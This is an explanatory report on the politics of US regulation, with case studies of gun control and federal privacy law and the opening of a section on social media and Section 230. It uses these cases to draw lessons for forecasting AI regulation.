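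Most regulation that protects the public from an industry falls under entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms bear the costs and everyone gains a little. By Olson's logic, such rules should almost never pass. Wilson attributes those that do to entrepreneurs, meaning politicians, campaigners or journalists who gain from championing an issue and can get the public angry enough to make opposition politically risky. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is a standard example. It is hard to predict when these rules will pass because they depend on such a person and a moment when people will listen.

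### The race between regulators and a growing industry

Olson and Wilson describe an industry that already exists. A new technology's industry is still gaining political strength, and *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) treats regulation as a race against that growth. Callander observes that society learns most of what it knows about a technology's harms by using it, so a regulator who acts early may choose the wrong rule. Waiting gives the regulator more information, but the use that reveals the harms also makes the industry larger and better able to stop the rule. As a warning, Callander cites cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

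A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose a regulator today has a 20% chance of knowing the right rule and a 90% chance of being able to impose one. Each year, the first rises by ten percentage points and the second falls by ten. The chance of getting the right rule in place is the product of the two, which is 18% now, rises to 30% after three or four years, and then falls. After eight years, the regulator is certain to know the right rule but has only a 10% chance of being able to impose it. The real rates could differ, but if the chance of being able to impose a rule falls quickly enough, the best time to act is before the evidence is complete.

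Callander says an industry's market value doesn't translate directly into political power. That power depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and whether its workers live where the votes count. A valuable firm can therefore be politically weak if it employs few people and the public distrusts it.

This suggests two remedies. Congress could give an agency clear authority over the technology early, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. The filibuster, which now makes it hard to pass rules, would then make it hard to take away the agency's powers, though the industry might gain influence over the agency. Alternatively, regulators could try to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and public goodwill, so that no single group of firms has all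 three.

The industry may not always win if regulators wait. In the lobbying data, when one side had strong resources, the other tended to have them too, and an industry that grows quickly may gain opponents as quickly as allies. The theory also doesn't easily explain rules imposed on rich, long-established industries. The tobacco and ozone cases test it, because both industries were already large when the rules came.

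### Five conditions

This research points to five features of an issue that should affect whether the US adopts a binding rule.

**Regulation is less likely when an industry is concentrated and united.** A few large firms that agree with each other can organise easily and have a lot to lose. Regulation becomes more likely when the industry splits. In the last year of the Clinton administration, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%. Refiners fought the rule, but car manufacturers sided with environmental groups after a new report showed that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions far more than redesigning engines. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who studies state AI laws, argues that the AI industry has so few major firms that coordination should be easy, and that if they all agree, it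 will be hard to get them to do something they don't want to do.

**How far the issue divides the parties.** A partisan issue should be less likely to produce a law, because most laws need votes from both parties. Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law got 77 votes in the Senate, according to Curry and Lee, and Binder found more gridlock when the parties were further apart. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy changed just as often on the partisan issues in their sample as on the others. Their data come from a less polarised period and include changes that presidents and agencies made alone, which don't need the other party's votes.

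The president's position had a much larger effect in the same data. Challengers had an estimated 24% chance of getting some change within two years if the administration was not defending the status quo, and 6% if it was. When the administration pushed for change, the status quo's chance of surviving two years fell from 88% to 29%. The president's position is not one of the five conditions because it can reverse after a single election, while those usually change slowly. But a forecast covering several years has to allow for a change of president.

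Congress is more likely to act when people can see a harm and know who caused it, because campaigners can use it to build support and politicians run a risk by doing nothing. Congress can move very quickly after a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and may open the way to legislation. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are an extreme example. Eight of the 35 salient issues in that Congress came directly from the attacks, and Congress and the president acted on all eight. They still deadlocked on just under half of the others, so a focusing event speeds up action on the problem it exposes but does little for the rest of the agenda. Harm that is slow, visible only in statistics or of disputed origin should lead to much less action.

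**Compliance costs and substitutes.** Firms fight hardest when a rule threatens their main business. They have less reason to resist if they can switch to another product at modest cost, and a firm that sells the substitute may even want the rule. In Wilson's terms, the issue then moves from entrepreneurial to interest-group politics, with organised money on both sides. Industry can still lose when costs are high. The sulphur rule went through even though it required expensive new equipment and threatened to bankrupt many small refineries in the West.

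**Binding rules should be more likely where states, courts or agencies already have the authority to act without Congress**, because supporters have more chances to get them. After Congress dropped a provision from a trade bill that would have allowed cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. But rules made this way are easier to undo. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department limited the land that mining companies could use for processing sites, and President George W. Bush's appointees dropped the limit after he took office in 2001.

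The conditions overlap, since a cheap substitute can also split an industry, and a harm with an obvious culprit is easier to take to court. There are also too few cases to estimate how much each condition matters. Even if each of the five conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and guns, privacy, social media, ozone and tobacco cover at most five. Someone who looked at the outcomes first could easily find a set of conditions that explained all five cases. Taking the conditions from research on other issues reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the broad outcomes of these cases were already well known.

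## Why has gun control stalled in Congress despite public support?

Congress has tightened and loosened federal gun law several times each since 1934, usually with long gaps in between. This record is more mixed than gun control's reputation as the standard American example of a policy that most voters want and Congress does not pass.

The early laws followed violence that frightened the country. After the gang shootings of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress taxed machine guns and made their owners register them. It passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, within months of the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Firearms Laws* (2019) traces the later changes, and the table summarises them with the main Senate vote on each.

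| Year | What happened | Senate vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Gun Control Act: stricter dealer licensing, and more categories of people barred from having guns | 70–17 | Tighter |
| 1986 | Firearm Owners' Protection Act: fewer dealer inspections and no national gun registry, but a ban on new machine guns for private owners | 79–15 | Mostly looser |
| 1993 | Brady Act: background checks on people who buy from licensed dealers | 63–36 | Tighter |
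| 1994 | Ten-year ban on many "assault weapons" and large magazines, inside a crime bill | 61–38 | Tighter |
| 2004 | The 1994 ban expires | 52–47 to renew it, on a bill that then failed | Looser |
| 2005 | Gun makers and dealers gain immunity from most lawsuits over misuse of their guns | 65–31 | Looser |
| 2013 | Background checks for sales at gun shows and online | 54–46, six votes short | No change |
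| 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | 65–33 | Tighter |

People who say Congress ignores the public usually have in mind a 2013 Senate vote on background checks for gun buyers. The Brady Act requires licensed dealers to run these checks, but not people who occasionally sell guns from a private collection. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on an amendment that would have required checks on many private sales. More than 80% of Americans supported checks on private sales, and senators voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, but it needed 60 votes. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the amendment and voted against it only so that the rules would let him bring it back, but he never found the other five votes he needed.

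Congress passed the 2022 law a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Senate Republicans joined all 50 Democrats in voting for it. The law required closer background checks on buyers under 21, barred more people convicted of abusing a dating partner from having guns, and created specific federal crimes for gun trafficking and for buying a gun on someone else's behalf. It did not extend background checks to all private sales or bring back the assault weapons ban.

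The rate at which Congress passes gun restrictions looks lower when counted by bill than by two-year Congress. Cohen and Long (2025), in *Firearms*, found more than 100 bills since 1989 that would have banned assault weapons or parts for them, and Congress has enacted one such ban. Of the 29 Congresses since the one that passed the 1968 Act, two (7%) adopted a major new restriction, in 1993–94 and 2022. Including narrower restrictions, such as the 1986 machine-gun ban and a 1996 law disarming people convicted of domestic violence misdemeanours, raises the number to at least five (17%).

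The next few years look difficult for supporters of stricter laws. *Raskin Pledges Gun Control Push If He Helms House Judiciary* (Knighton, 2026), an article on a pro-gun site, reports that Representative Jamie Raskin has promised to push gun control if he chairs the House Judiciary Committee. But even with their new Senate majority, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Four Republicans voted for the 2013 amendment, and three of them have left the Senate. Meanwhile, supporters are largely defending existing rules. *House Democrats Demand DOJ Keep Blocking Handgun Sales to Young Adults* (Edwards, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked the Justice Department in October to reinstate a ban on those sales. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter laws, is fighting a federal proposal that would make states accept people carrying concealed guns under other states'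 rules.

### Broad support against intense opposition

In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asks why the United States never produced a mass movement for gun control, despite so much gun violence and so many people who want stricter laws. She thinks the gun lobby is only part of the answer, and that supporters of gun control also made choices that left them without an organised base.

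The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' organisation, had three to four million members when Goss summarised her research in *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control* in 2012. Gun-control groups had followers in the tens of thousands. The difference fits Olson's theory that large groups struggle to organise but can overcome the problem by offering benefits that only members receive. The NRA offers a magazine, shooting facilities and a social life, while gun-control groups can offer only the cause. Someone who joins for the shooting range also adds to the NRA's political strength.

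Advocates struggled to turn public support into law partly because foundations were wary of gun control and attached limits on lobbying to their grants. Advocates also lacked the large membership groups of earlier decades. In the 1930s the General Federation of Women's Clubs, with two million members, had pressed Congress to act on gangland violence, but women's organisations of that size later declined, and smaller groups run by professionals replaced them. Goss criticises advocates for lobbying for handgun bans before building local support, which provoked gun owners and helped the NRA take a no-compromise position. She also faults them for seeking national laws instead of accumulating smaller wins in states and cities.

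The gun control movement has grown since Goss's account. By 2015 she thought it might no longer be missing, according to the sociologist David Yamane's post *The (No Longer) Missing Movement for Gun Control in America* (Gun Culture 2.0, 2024). Nine years after Sandy Hook, a better-organised movement helped to win the 2022 law, though the law was much narrower than the movement wanted.

Matthew Lacombe, another political scientist, read the 422 editorials on gun control that the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, published between 1930 and 2008, and more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers. About 80% of the editorials promoted gun ownership as a social identity, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2018). They described gun owners as "law-abiding" and "patriotic", and supporters of regulation as "fanatic"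 or "Communist". Letters from NRA members often used the same language, which suggests that the magazine influenced how members argued. The evidence can't show how many of them would have been politically active anyway, and people who write to newspapers are unusually committed.

Lacombe's explanation helps show why small proposals meet such strong resistance. A background check takes little time, but if owning a gun is part of who someone is, a politician who wants more checks appears to distrust people like them, and the size of the burden matters less. Senators then have to weigh a large group that mildly favours a bill against a smaller group that will remember how they voted.

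The parties have also increasingly divided over guns. In *Firepower*, Lacombe dates the NRA's move into partisan politics to the 1970s. As late as 1986, a House with a Democratic majority voted 292 to 130 to loosen gun law. By 2013, only four of 45 Republican senators supported wider background checks. Goss notes that many Democrats had also become nervous about gun control, because they believed supporting it had cost Al Gore the presidency in 2000.

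Democrats may have overestimated the electoral danger of supporting gun control. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, compared counties before and after mass shootings and found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of vote share where one occurred. The effect is modest and limited to a few places, but it is evidence against the belief that the gun issue only hurts Democrats.

### The Second Amendment

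Gun owners have a constitutional right that most regulated industries and their customers lack. The Supreme Court ruled in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it extended the right to carrying guns in public and changed how judges decide whether gun laws are constitutional. The Court issued *Bruen* on the same day the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act.

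After *Heller*, most courts weighed a law's burden on gun owners against its benefits to public safety. Under *Bruen*, a judge first asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, evidence that the law saves lives is not enough, and the government must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns, usually by finding old laws that resemble it.

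The Court applied this test in June 2026 to a Hawaii law that banned people from bringing guns onto private property without the owner's consent. Hawaii cited colonial laws against unauthorised hunting on private land. The justices struck down the Hawaii law by six votes to three because they found the colonial laws too different from it, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court invalidates Hawaii gun possession law* (2026) reports. A week earlier they had unanimously limited a federal ban on gun possession by users of illegal drugs. Some restrictions do survive, such as the federal law disarming people under domestic violence restraining orders, which the Court upheld by eight votes to one in 2024.

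On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard challenges to bans on AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. The challengers argue that the Constitution protects these rifles because so many Americans own them. Four justices have shown sympathy for such challenges, so the result probably depends on Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, according to Bragg (2026) in *Supreme Court asks*. She expects a decision by summer 2027.

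If the challengers win, delay will have weakened the legal case for a ban. Callander's model of regulation as a race assumes that a growing industry gains political power. Growing gun sales could also give the guns legal protection, because the argument for protecting a type of rifle that few people owned in 1994 would have been weaker then than it is now that millions own one.

The Constitution explains less of the earlier stalemate. Congress let the 1994 ban expire four years before *Heller*, and the 2013 amendment failed in the Senate with no court involved.

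### What mass shootings change

People who hope that a warning shot would lead to AI regulation assume that disasters lead to new rules. Guns offer an unusually good test of this, because the US has had many mass shootings and has 50 state legislatures that could respond. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and the 3,199 gun laws that states enacted between 1990 and 2014, along with the mass shootings of the period. It counts shootings in which someone killed at least four people, excluding gang and drug violence and most killings within families.

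They then compared the change in a state's lawmaking after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends. It works only if shootings don't tend to occur in states that were about to change their laws anyway. Luca and colleagues checked 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted where shootings happened, so they controlled for it.

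A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced over the following year in the state where it happened by 15%, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Shootings with more deaths and more television coverage led to more bills. By a rough estimate, it took 125 ordinary gun murders to have the same effect on bills as one death in a mass shooting.

Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting increased the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions by 115% in states with Republican-controlled legislatures. They found no significant effect on laws in either direction in states with Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall increase in laws that tightened restrictions. Pairs of coders classified each law from a summary, without knowing which state or party had passed it.

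The two coders disagreed about nearly half the laws, so the analysis of loosening and tightening uses only 37% of them. The estimates for tightening are also imprecise, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, laws tightening restrictions did increase under both parties, but that finding is based on only 11 cases.

Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a single mass shooting. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. Within a month, the state's Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and allowed judges to order guns temporarily taken from people they considered dangerous. The next year it passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools. Supporters of each law could say they were preventing another Parkland, because they disagreed about whether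 guns put people in danger or protected them.

Comparing states can't measure the federal response, because a national change affects every state at once. The five shootings with the most television coverage between 1989 and 2014 were Columbine, Virginia Tech, the attack on Representative Gabrielle Giffords, the Aurora cinema shooting and Sandy Hook. None led to a major new federal restriction, though Virginia Tech led to a law improving the records used in background checks. In this record, shootings that draw wide attention reliably lead to proposals, and the party in power largely determines what becomes law.

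That should lower confidence that an AI disaster would bring strict rules, even if it brought hundreds of bills. A legislature that distrusted the industry might restrict it, while one that saw AI as the best defence against AI might give companies more money and fewer limits. Disasters can still help supporters of regulation, especially when a majority already agrees on the remedy and lacks only the urgency to pass it.

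### Fifty different gun policies

Federal gun law mostly sets a minimum, and states can add to it. Eleven states and the District of Columbia ban or restrict assault weapons, according to a Giffords Law Center count that Bragg cites. Connecticut tightened its ban in April 2013, the same month the Senate rejected wider background checks. But more than half the states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit.

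Party control explains much of this split, and new proposals don't necessarily narrow it. Texas legislators filed dozens of gun-control bills after the November 2026 elections (Bitonel, 2026, *Dozens of Texas gun control bills introduced after Democrats win midterms*), but the state's Republican legislature has repeatedly loosened its gun laws. Even where strict laws pass, local officials may resist them. When the UCLA Anderson Review reported on the mass shootings research, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

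One state's strict gun law also has little effect on the rest of the country. A manufacturer can sell a modified rifle in Connecticut and the standard one elsewhere, and guns are easy to carry across state borders.

Federal agencies have had trouble regulating guns without new laws from Congress. After a gunman killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the first Trump administration used the old federal definition of a machine gun to ban bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by six votes to three because bump stocks did not fit that definition. The case did not involve the Second Amendment. Any agency that stretches an old law to cover a new product runs the same risk.

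### How guns score, and what AI shares

On the five conditions, guns look like a hard case for federal regulation, though not on every count.

| Condition | Guns | Chance of a federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | Makers and dealers oppose most new rules, and millions of organised owners support them | Lower |
| Party division | Wide, and wider than in 1986 | Lower |
| Visible and traceable harm | Mass shootings are highly visible, but most gun deaths are not, and blame falls on the shooter | Mixed |
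| Compliance costs and substitutes | Background checks are cheap, but owners of a banned gun may accept no substitute | Mixed |
| Other routes to a rule | States can act, but the Second Amendment limits them and federal law blocks most suits against the industry | Mixed, and getting worse |

Public mass shootings caused 940 of the 856,897 gun deaths between 1989 and 2014, or 0.1%, while suicides made up 55%, according to slides by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*. The deaths that attract attention are therefore unlike most of the deaths that a law might prevent. A debate that follows the news will also concentrate on rifles, though Bragg reports that handguns were involved in 53% of reported gun murders in 2024 and rifles of all kinds in 3%.

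A bill to regulate AI faces the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, and broad support in polls won't help much if few supporters vote on the issue. A law written in response to an AI disaster could miss most of the harms that AI causes every day, because the disaster might be unlike them. Agencies that apply older statutes to AI could lose in court, as the government did when it tried to ban bump stocks.

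The biggest differences between guns and AI are that no constitutional provision protects AI as the Second Amendment protects guns, and no organisation of AI users resembles the NRA, with millions of members who see regulation as an attack on who they are. Companies may win some cases by arguing that AI rules violate free speech, but the government doesn't have to find a similar eighteenth-century law for every AI safety requirement. Congress also hasn't given AI developers the kind of immunity it gave gun makers in 2005.

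AI has no voting bloc comparable to gun owners, but that difference could shrink. Gun owners became a dependable bloc partly because the NRA worked at it, and the NRA editorials Lacombe studied span nearly eight decades. AI companies have many customers, some very attached to the product, and could try to mobilise them against a bill. But a customer who would be annoyed to lose a tool is much less committed than an NRA member who writes to a senator whenever a gun bill comes up. Forecasts of AI regulation should therefore use the gun record as evidence about the Senate and about disasters, and discount the part of the failure that came from organised gun owners and the courts.

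## Why does the US have no general federal privacy law?

The US still has no general federal privacy law, although many of the companies it would regulate have spent years asking for one. Gun makers and organised gun owners, by contrast, mostly want Congress to leave them alone.

A general privacy law limits what companies in most industries may do with personal data, and usually gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data. The US has separate federal laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, and 23 states have general laws of their own. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked Congress to set basic privacy rules for commercial websites. Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the 26 years since.

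### Three bills since 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to passing. It would have stopped most organisations from collecting more data than they reasonably needed to provide a service, with exceptions for 17 permitted purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2.

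Both committee votes against the bill came from California Democrats, whose state already had a strong privacy law that the bill would have largely overridden. One of them, Anna Eshoo, proposed letting states go further than the federal law. The committee's Democratic chair, Frank Pallone, refused because he risked losing Republican support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). Nancy Pelosi, the House Speaker and also a Californian, then declined to bring the bill to a vote in the full House.

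Privacy advocates were divided too. In the letter *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked Pelosi to hold a vote. Californians for Consumer Privacy, which had campaigned for the state's law, called the bill a "Trojan horse". Kerry (2026) writes in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* that some influential California representatives would have defied Pelosi if the bill had reached the floor. It also faced trouble in the Senate, where Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement too weak.

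Cantwell helped write the next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who had taken over the House committee. Like the 2022 bill, it would have overridden many state laws and let people sue companies. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the new bill would have allowed lawsuits immediately, whereas the 2022 bill would have delayed them for two years.

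To win over Republicans, McMorris Rodgers dropped the bill's ban on discriminatory uses of personal data, which cost it the support of many Democrats and civil rights groups. Republican leaders still objected. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, cited the bill's right to sue, according to The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*. The day before the committee vote, he and Speaker Mike Johnson reportedly met the committee's Republicans without inviting McMorris Rodgers. The next day a staff member cancelled the session five minutes before it was due to start, according to *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

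House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act in 2026 without Democrats, and all 11 sponsors listed in LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) are Republican. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, and it would not give individuals the right to sue over violations. Companies could collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclose, which in practice means the purposes in their privacy policies. At a hearing in June, Democrats argued that the bill would weaken protection in states with stronger laws.

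The SECURE Data Act never had enough support to advance, so nobody had to block it. In July, Duball (2026) reported in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that the bill was stuck in committee and that neither party's senators treated general privacy law as an immediate priority. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, called the chance of a law by the end of the year "vanishingly small" in Quinlan (2026), *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*. The bill expires when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then run the committees, so a bill on the same terms is unlikely to get a vote. A bill that Democrats prefer would need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

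### Why no law can look better than a compromise

All three bills faced disputes over preemption and the private right of action. Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called these "endgame" issues in 2019. Negotiators can draw on plenty of wording in existing laws for either one, but choosing is a political decision that they leave until last.

The dispute over preemption is about whether federal law should be a floor that states can build on or a ceiling that they can't exceed. Suppose we score privacy protection from 0 to 10, and California has 7, four other states have 4 and the remaining 45 have 0. A federal law that scored 5 and overrode state laws would raise protection in 49 states but lower it in California. The scores are invented, but in mid-2022 only five states had general privacy laws, and California's objections were enough to keep the bill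 from a vote in the full House.

Now 23 states have general laws, so many more legislators have a state law to protect. If the 22 other than California all score 4, a federal ceiling of 3 would reduce protection in nearly half the states. Kerry describes the SECURE Data Act as close to the lowest common denominator of the state laws. A coalition of 15 attorneys general and state agencies opposed it in June, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). Hawaii's consumer protection office joined them even though the state has no general privacy law, because a ceiling would stop the state from passing a strong one later. Some state officials would accept a high enough ceiling. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was willing to support a federal law at least as strong as Colorado's.

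Democrats want a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that break the law. Republicans and business groups fear class actions, and they often cite an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, that lets people claim $1,000 or more without proving any loss. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under it. At $1,000 each, ten million users could claim $10 billion. As safeguards, the 2022 bill would have required people to notify the FTC or their state attorney general before suing and, in some cases, to give the company a chance to fix the problem.

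If talks on a federal law fail, both sides keep something they value. Californians keep their state law. Businesses have to follow a growing number of state laws, but few of these expose them to private lawsuits. House staff defending the SECURE Data Act told S&P Global (2026) that no state's general privacy law allows such lawsuits, though California lets people sue over data breaches. For a Republican who dislikes class actions, a federal law that allowed them nationwide could be worse than the current mix of state laws.

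Kerry thinks a general law can pass only as a grand bargain in which Democrats let it override state laws and Republicans accept strong protections and some right to sue. The 2022 and 2024 bills both began as versions of this bargain. Democratic leaders blocked the first because it would have overridden state laws, and Republican leaders blocked the second largely because it would have let people sue. Each compromise lost votes in both parties, and congressional leaders could stop a bill without a vote of the full House.

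### An industry that wants a federal law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has asked for a single national privacy law for more than a decade, according to *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The technology industry widely supported the 2022 bill, though sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies wanted to block California's law before it took full effect. Watts (2026), who heads Kentucky's chamber of commerce, told the House that more than 120 state and local chambers backed the 2026 bill.

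Business groups want a federal privacy law that replaces stronger state rules, and oppose one that adds to them or that individuals can enforce. When House leaders cancelled the 2024 vote on the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the chance to change the bill's provisions on preemption and lawsuits. In *APRA Markup Cancelation Is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024), it asked for a law resembling those of Texas and Virginia, which only the state can enforce.

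They argue that complying with many different laws is expensive. The Chamber's statement for the 2026 hearing cites an estimate that 50 separate state laws could cost $1 trillion more than one federal law. That estimate probably doesn't reflect present costs, since fewer than half the states have a general law and most of those laws share a template. Still, they have a real motive to avoid the expense of complying with many laws, which distinguishes privacy from guns.

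But business groups haven't got the federal law they want either. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found, that money is more useful for blocking change than for achieving it. Privacy is therefore evidence that Congress struggles to choose between rival versions of a law when several groups can each block the version they dislike. It is only weak evidence that an industry can stop Congress from regulating it whenever it likes.

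### The narrower laws that did pass

Congress has passed several laws on particular kinds of personal data, and it settled the two disputes differently each time.

| Law | What it covers | What prompted it | Can people sue? | Can states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1974) | Federal agencies' records about people | Watergate and worries about government databases | Yes | The law binds only federal agencies |
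| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Video rental records | A newspaper printed a Supreme Court nominee's rentals | Yes | Yes |
| Health privacy rules (2000, under a 1996 law) | Most doctors, hospitals and health insurers | The spread of electronic health records | No | Yes |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Websites that collect data from children under 13 | An FTC survey of children's websites | No | Only where state rules are consistent with it |

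The video law shows that Congress can act quickly on a small, vivid problem. In 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a reporter got a list of the Bork family's rentals from a local video shop, and the Washington City Paper printed it. The list was harmless, but any member of Congress who rented films could imagine the same thing happening to them. Congress passed the law the following year. It let customers claim at least $2,500 for a violation, but few businesses stood to lose much from it.

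In 1996 Congress gave itself three years to write a health privacy law and ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to write the rules if it failed. Congress missed the deadline, and the department published the rules in December 2000. Gridlock normally leaves current law in place, but here it led to new regulation because Congress had agreed in advance on what would happen if it couldn't agree later. Congress has set no such fallback for general privacy law.

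In June 1998, the FTC reported that 89% of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information from children and that fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. Congress passed the children's privacy law that October.

These laws faced fewer opponents than a general law would, because each covered only the government or one type of business. The harm was also easy to describe, and there were fewer state laws to defend against a federal override. A general law would affect retailers, advertisers, banks and app developers at the same time, and would address harms that people often don't notice. But these are only the bills that passed, so they don't show that narrow bills usually pass. A proposal to extend the children's law to teenagers, for example, has stalled.

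One of the narrow laws, the 1988 video rental law, has also made a general law harder to pass. Lawyers now use it to sue websites that share data about what people watch online. A House aide told S&P Global that such suits stretch the law far beyond what Congress intended, and the SECURE Data Act would repeal the 1988 law. The suits give Republicans who might tolerate a limited right to sue a reason to worry that it would be used much more widely than planned.

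### How much have the states done?

Twenty-three states had general privacy laws by November 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The subcommittee's chair had counted 22 at the June hearing, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports. By November 2025, no state had passed a new general law that year, and Bloomberg Law's *As States Fail to Pass Consumer Privacy Laws, AI Rules* (2025) suggested that AI had taken up legislators' attention. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont each passed one in 2026, though Vermont's doesn't take effect until 2028.

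The state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026) reports that all except California's follow a template from a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 but still haven't passed. Most of the laws let companies collect data for the purposes they disclose, but Maryland and Connecticut limit collection to what a service needs. States are now amending their laws, and the IAPP thinks it's hard to say whether the amendments are making them more or less alike.

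Some evidence suggests that industry shaped this template as it spread. In 2021, Virginia became the first state to adopt it, and Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill. Watts told Congress that the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce had brought interested groups together to work on that state's law. Evidence from two states doesn't establish how much influence companies had in the other 20, but the Chamber wants a federal law like Virginia's, which suggests that businesses find the template easy to accept.

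In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, paid for a campaign to put a strict privacy law on the California ballot. Legislators passed their own law in time for him to withdraw the measure, and in 2020 voters approved a stronger version. Ballot measures let supporters go around the legislature, where lobbyists have the most influence. There are no federal ballot measures, and about half the states don't have them either.

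Federal regulators have also acted without a new law. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. But that settlement bound only Facebook, and other firms could still write broad privacy policies and follow them.

### How privacy scores

After at least 26 years, the US still has no general federal privacy law, so by that measure regulation has failed. It has partly succeeded if binding rules from any source count, since nearly half the states have general privacy laws and Congress has passed laws covering health records, children's privacy and a few other areas.

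| Condition | Privacy | Chance of a general federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | Business groups largely agree, and they want a law that overrides the states | Higher for a weak law, lower for a strong one |
| Party division | Both parties want a law but disagree about lawsuits and state powers, and Democrats have also split by state | Lower |
| Visible and traceable harm | Usually diffuse, and people rarely know which company misused their data | Lower |
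| Compliance costs and substitutes | Low for rules like those most states have, high for strict limits on collecting data for advertising | Mixed |
| Other routes to a rule | States can act and have done so, which gives industry a reason to want a federal law and states a reason to oppose one | Mixed |

The harm condition may explain why Congress has never felt enough urgency to complete the bargain. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that Congress needs some motivation to put privacy ahead of the economy, immigration or national security. Data breaches are frequent, but each one does little harm to most of its victims.

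The privacy record suggests that Congress is unlikely to pass a general law, but a forecast in 2018, after California acted, that other states would also fail to act would have been badly wrong. Timing also seems to matter for a reason missing from Callander's race between regulators and industry, which is that a federal bill has more state laws to override the later it comes. A federal bill had to override five general state laws in 2022, and one in 2027 would have to override 23. As with privacy, AI companies that want one national rule have an incentive to push for it before more states act, and states that have already passed AI laws have a reason to resist.

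## Has Congress failed to regulate social media?

A general privacy law would limit the data that social media companies collect, but most complaints about these companies concern the posts they carry and the features that keep people scrolling. Congress has passed no general law on either, though it has passed narrower laws on TikTok's ownership and on intimate images. In 2026, juries and state attorneys general secured money and design changes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, while Congress was still arguing over a bill from 2022.

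### Section 230

If a newspaper prints a letter that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft, the shopkeeper can sue both the writer and the newspaper, but if someone posts the same accusation on Facebook, the shopkeeper can sue only the person who posted it. The difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services from liability for removing posts in good faith.

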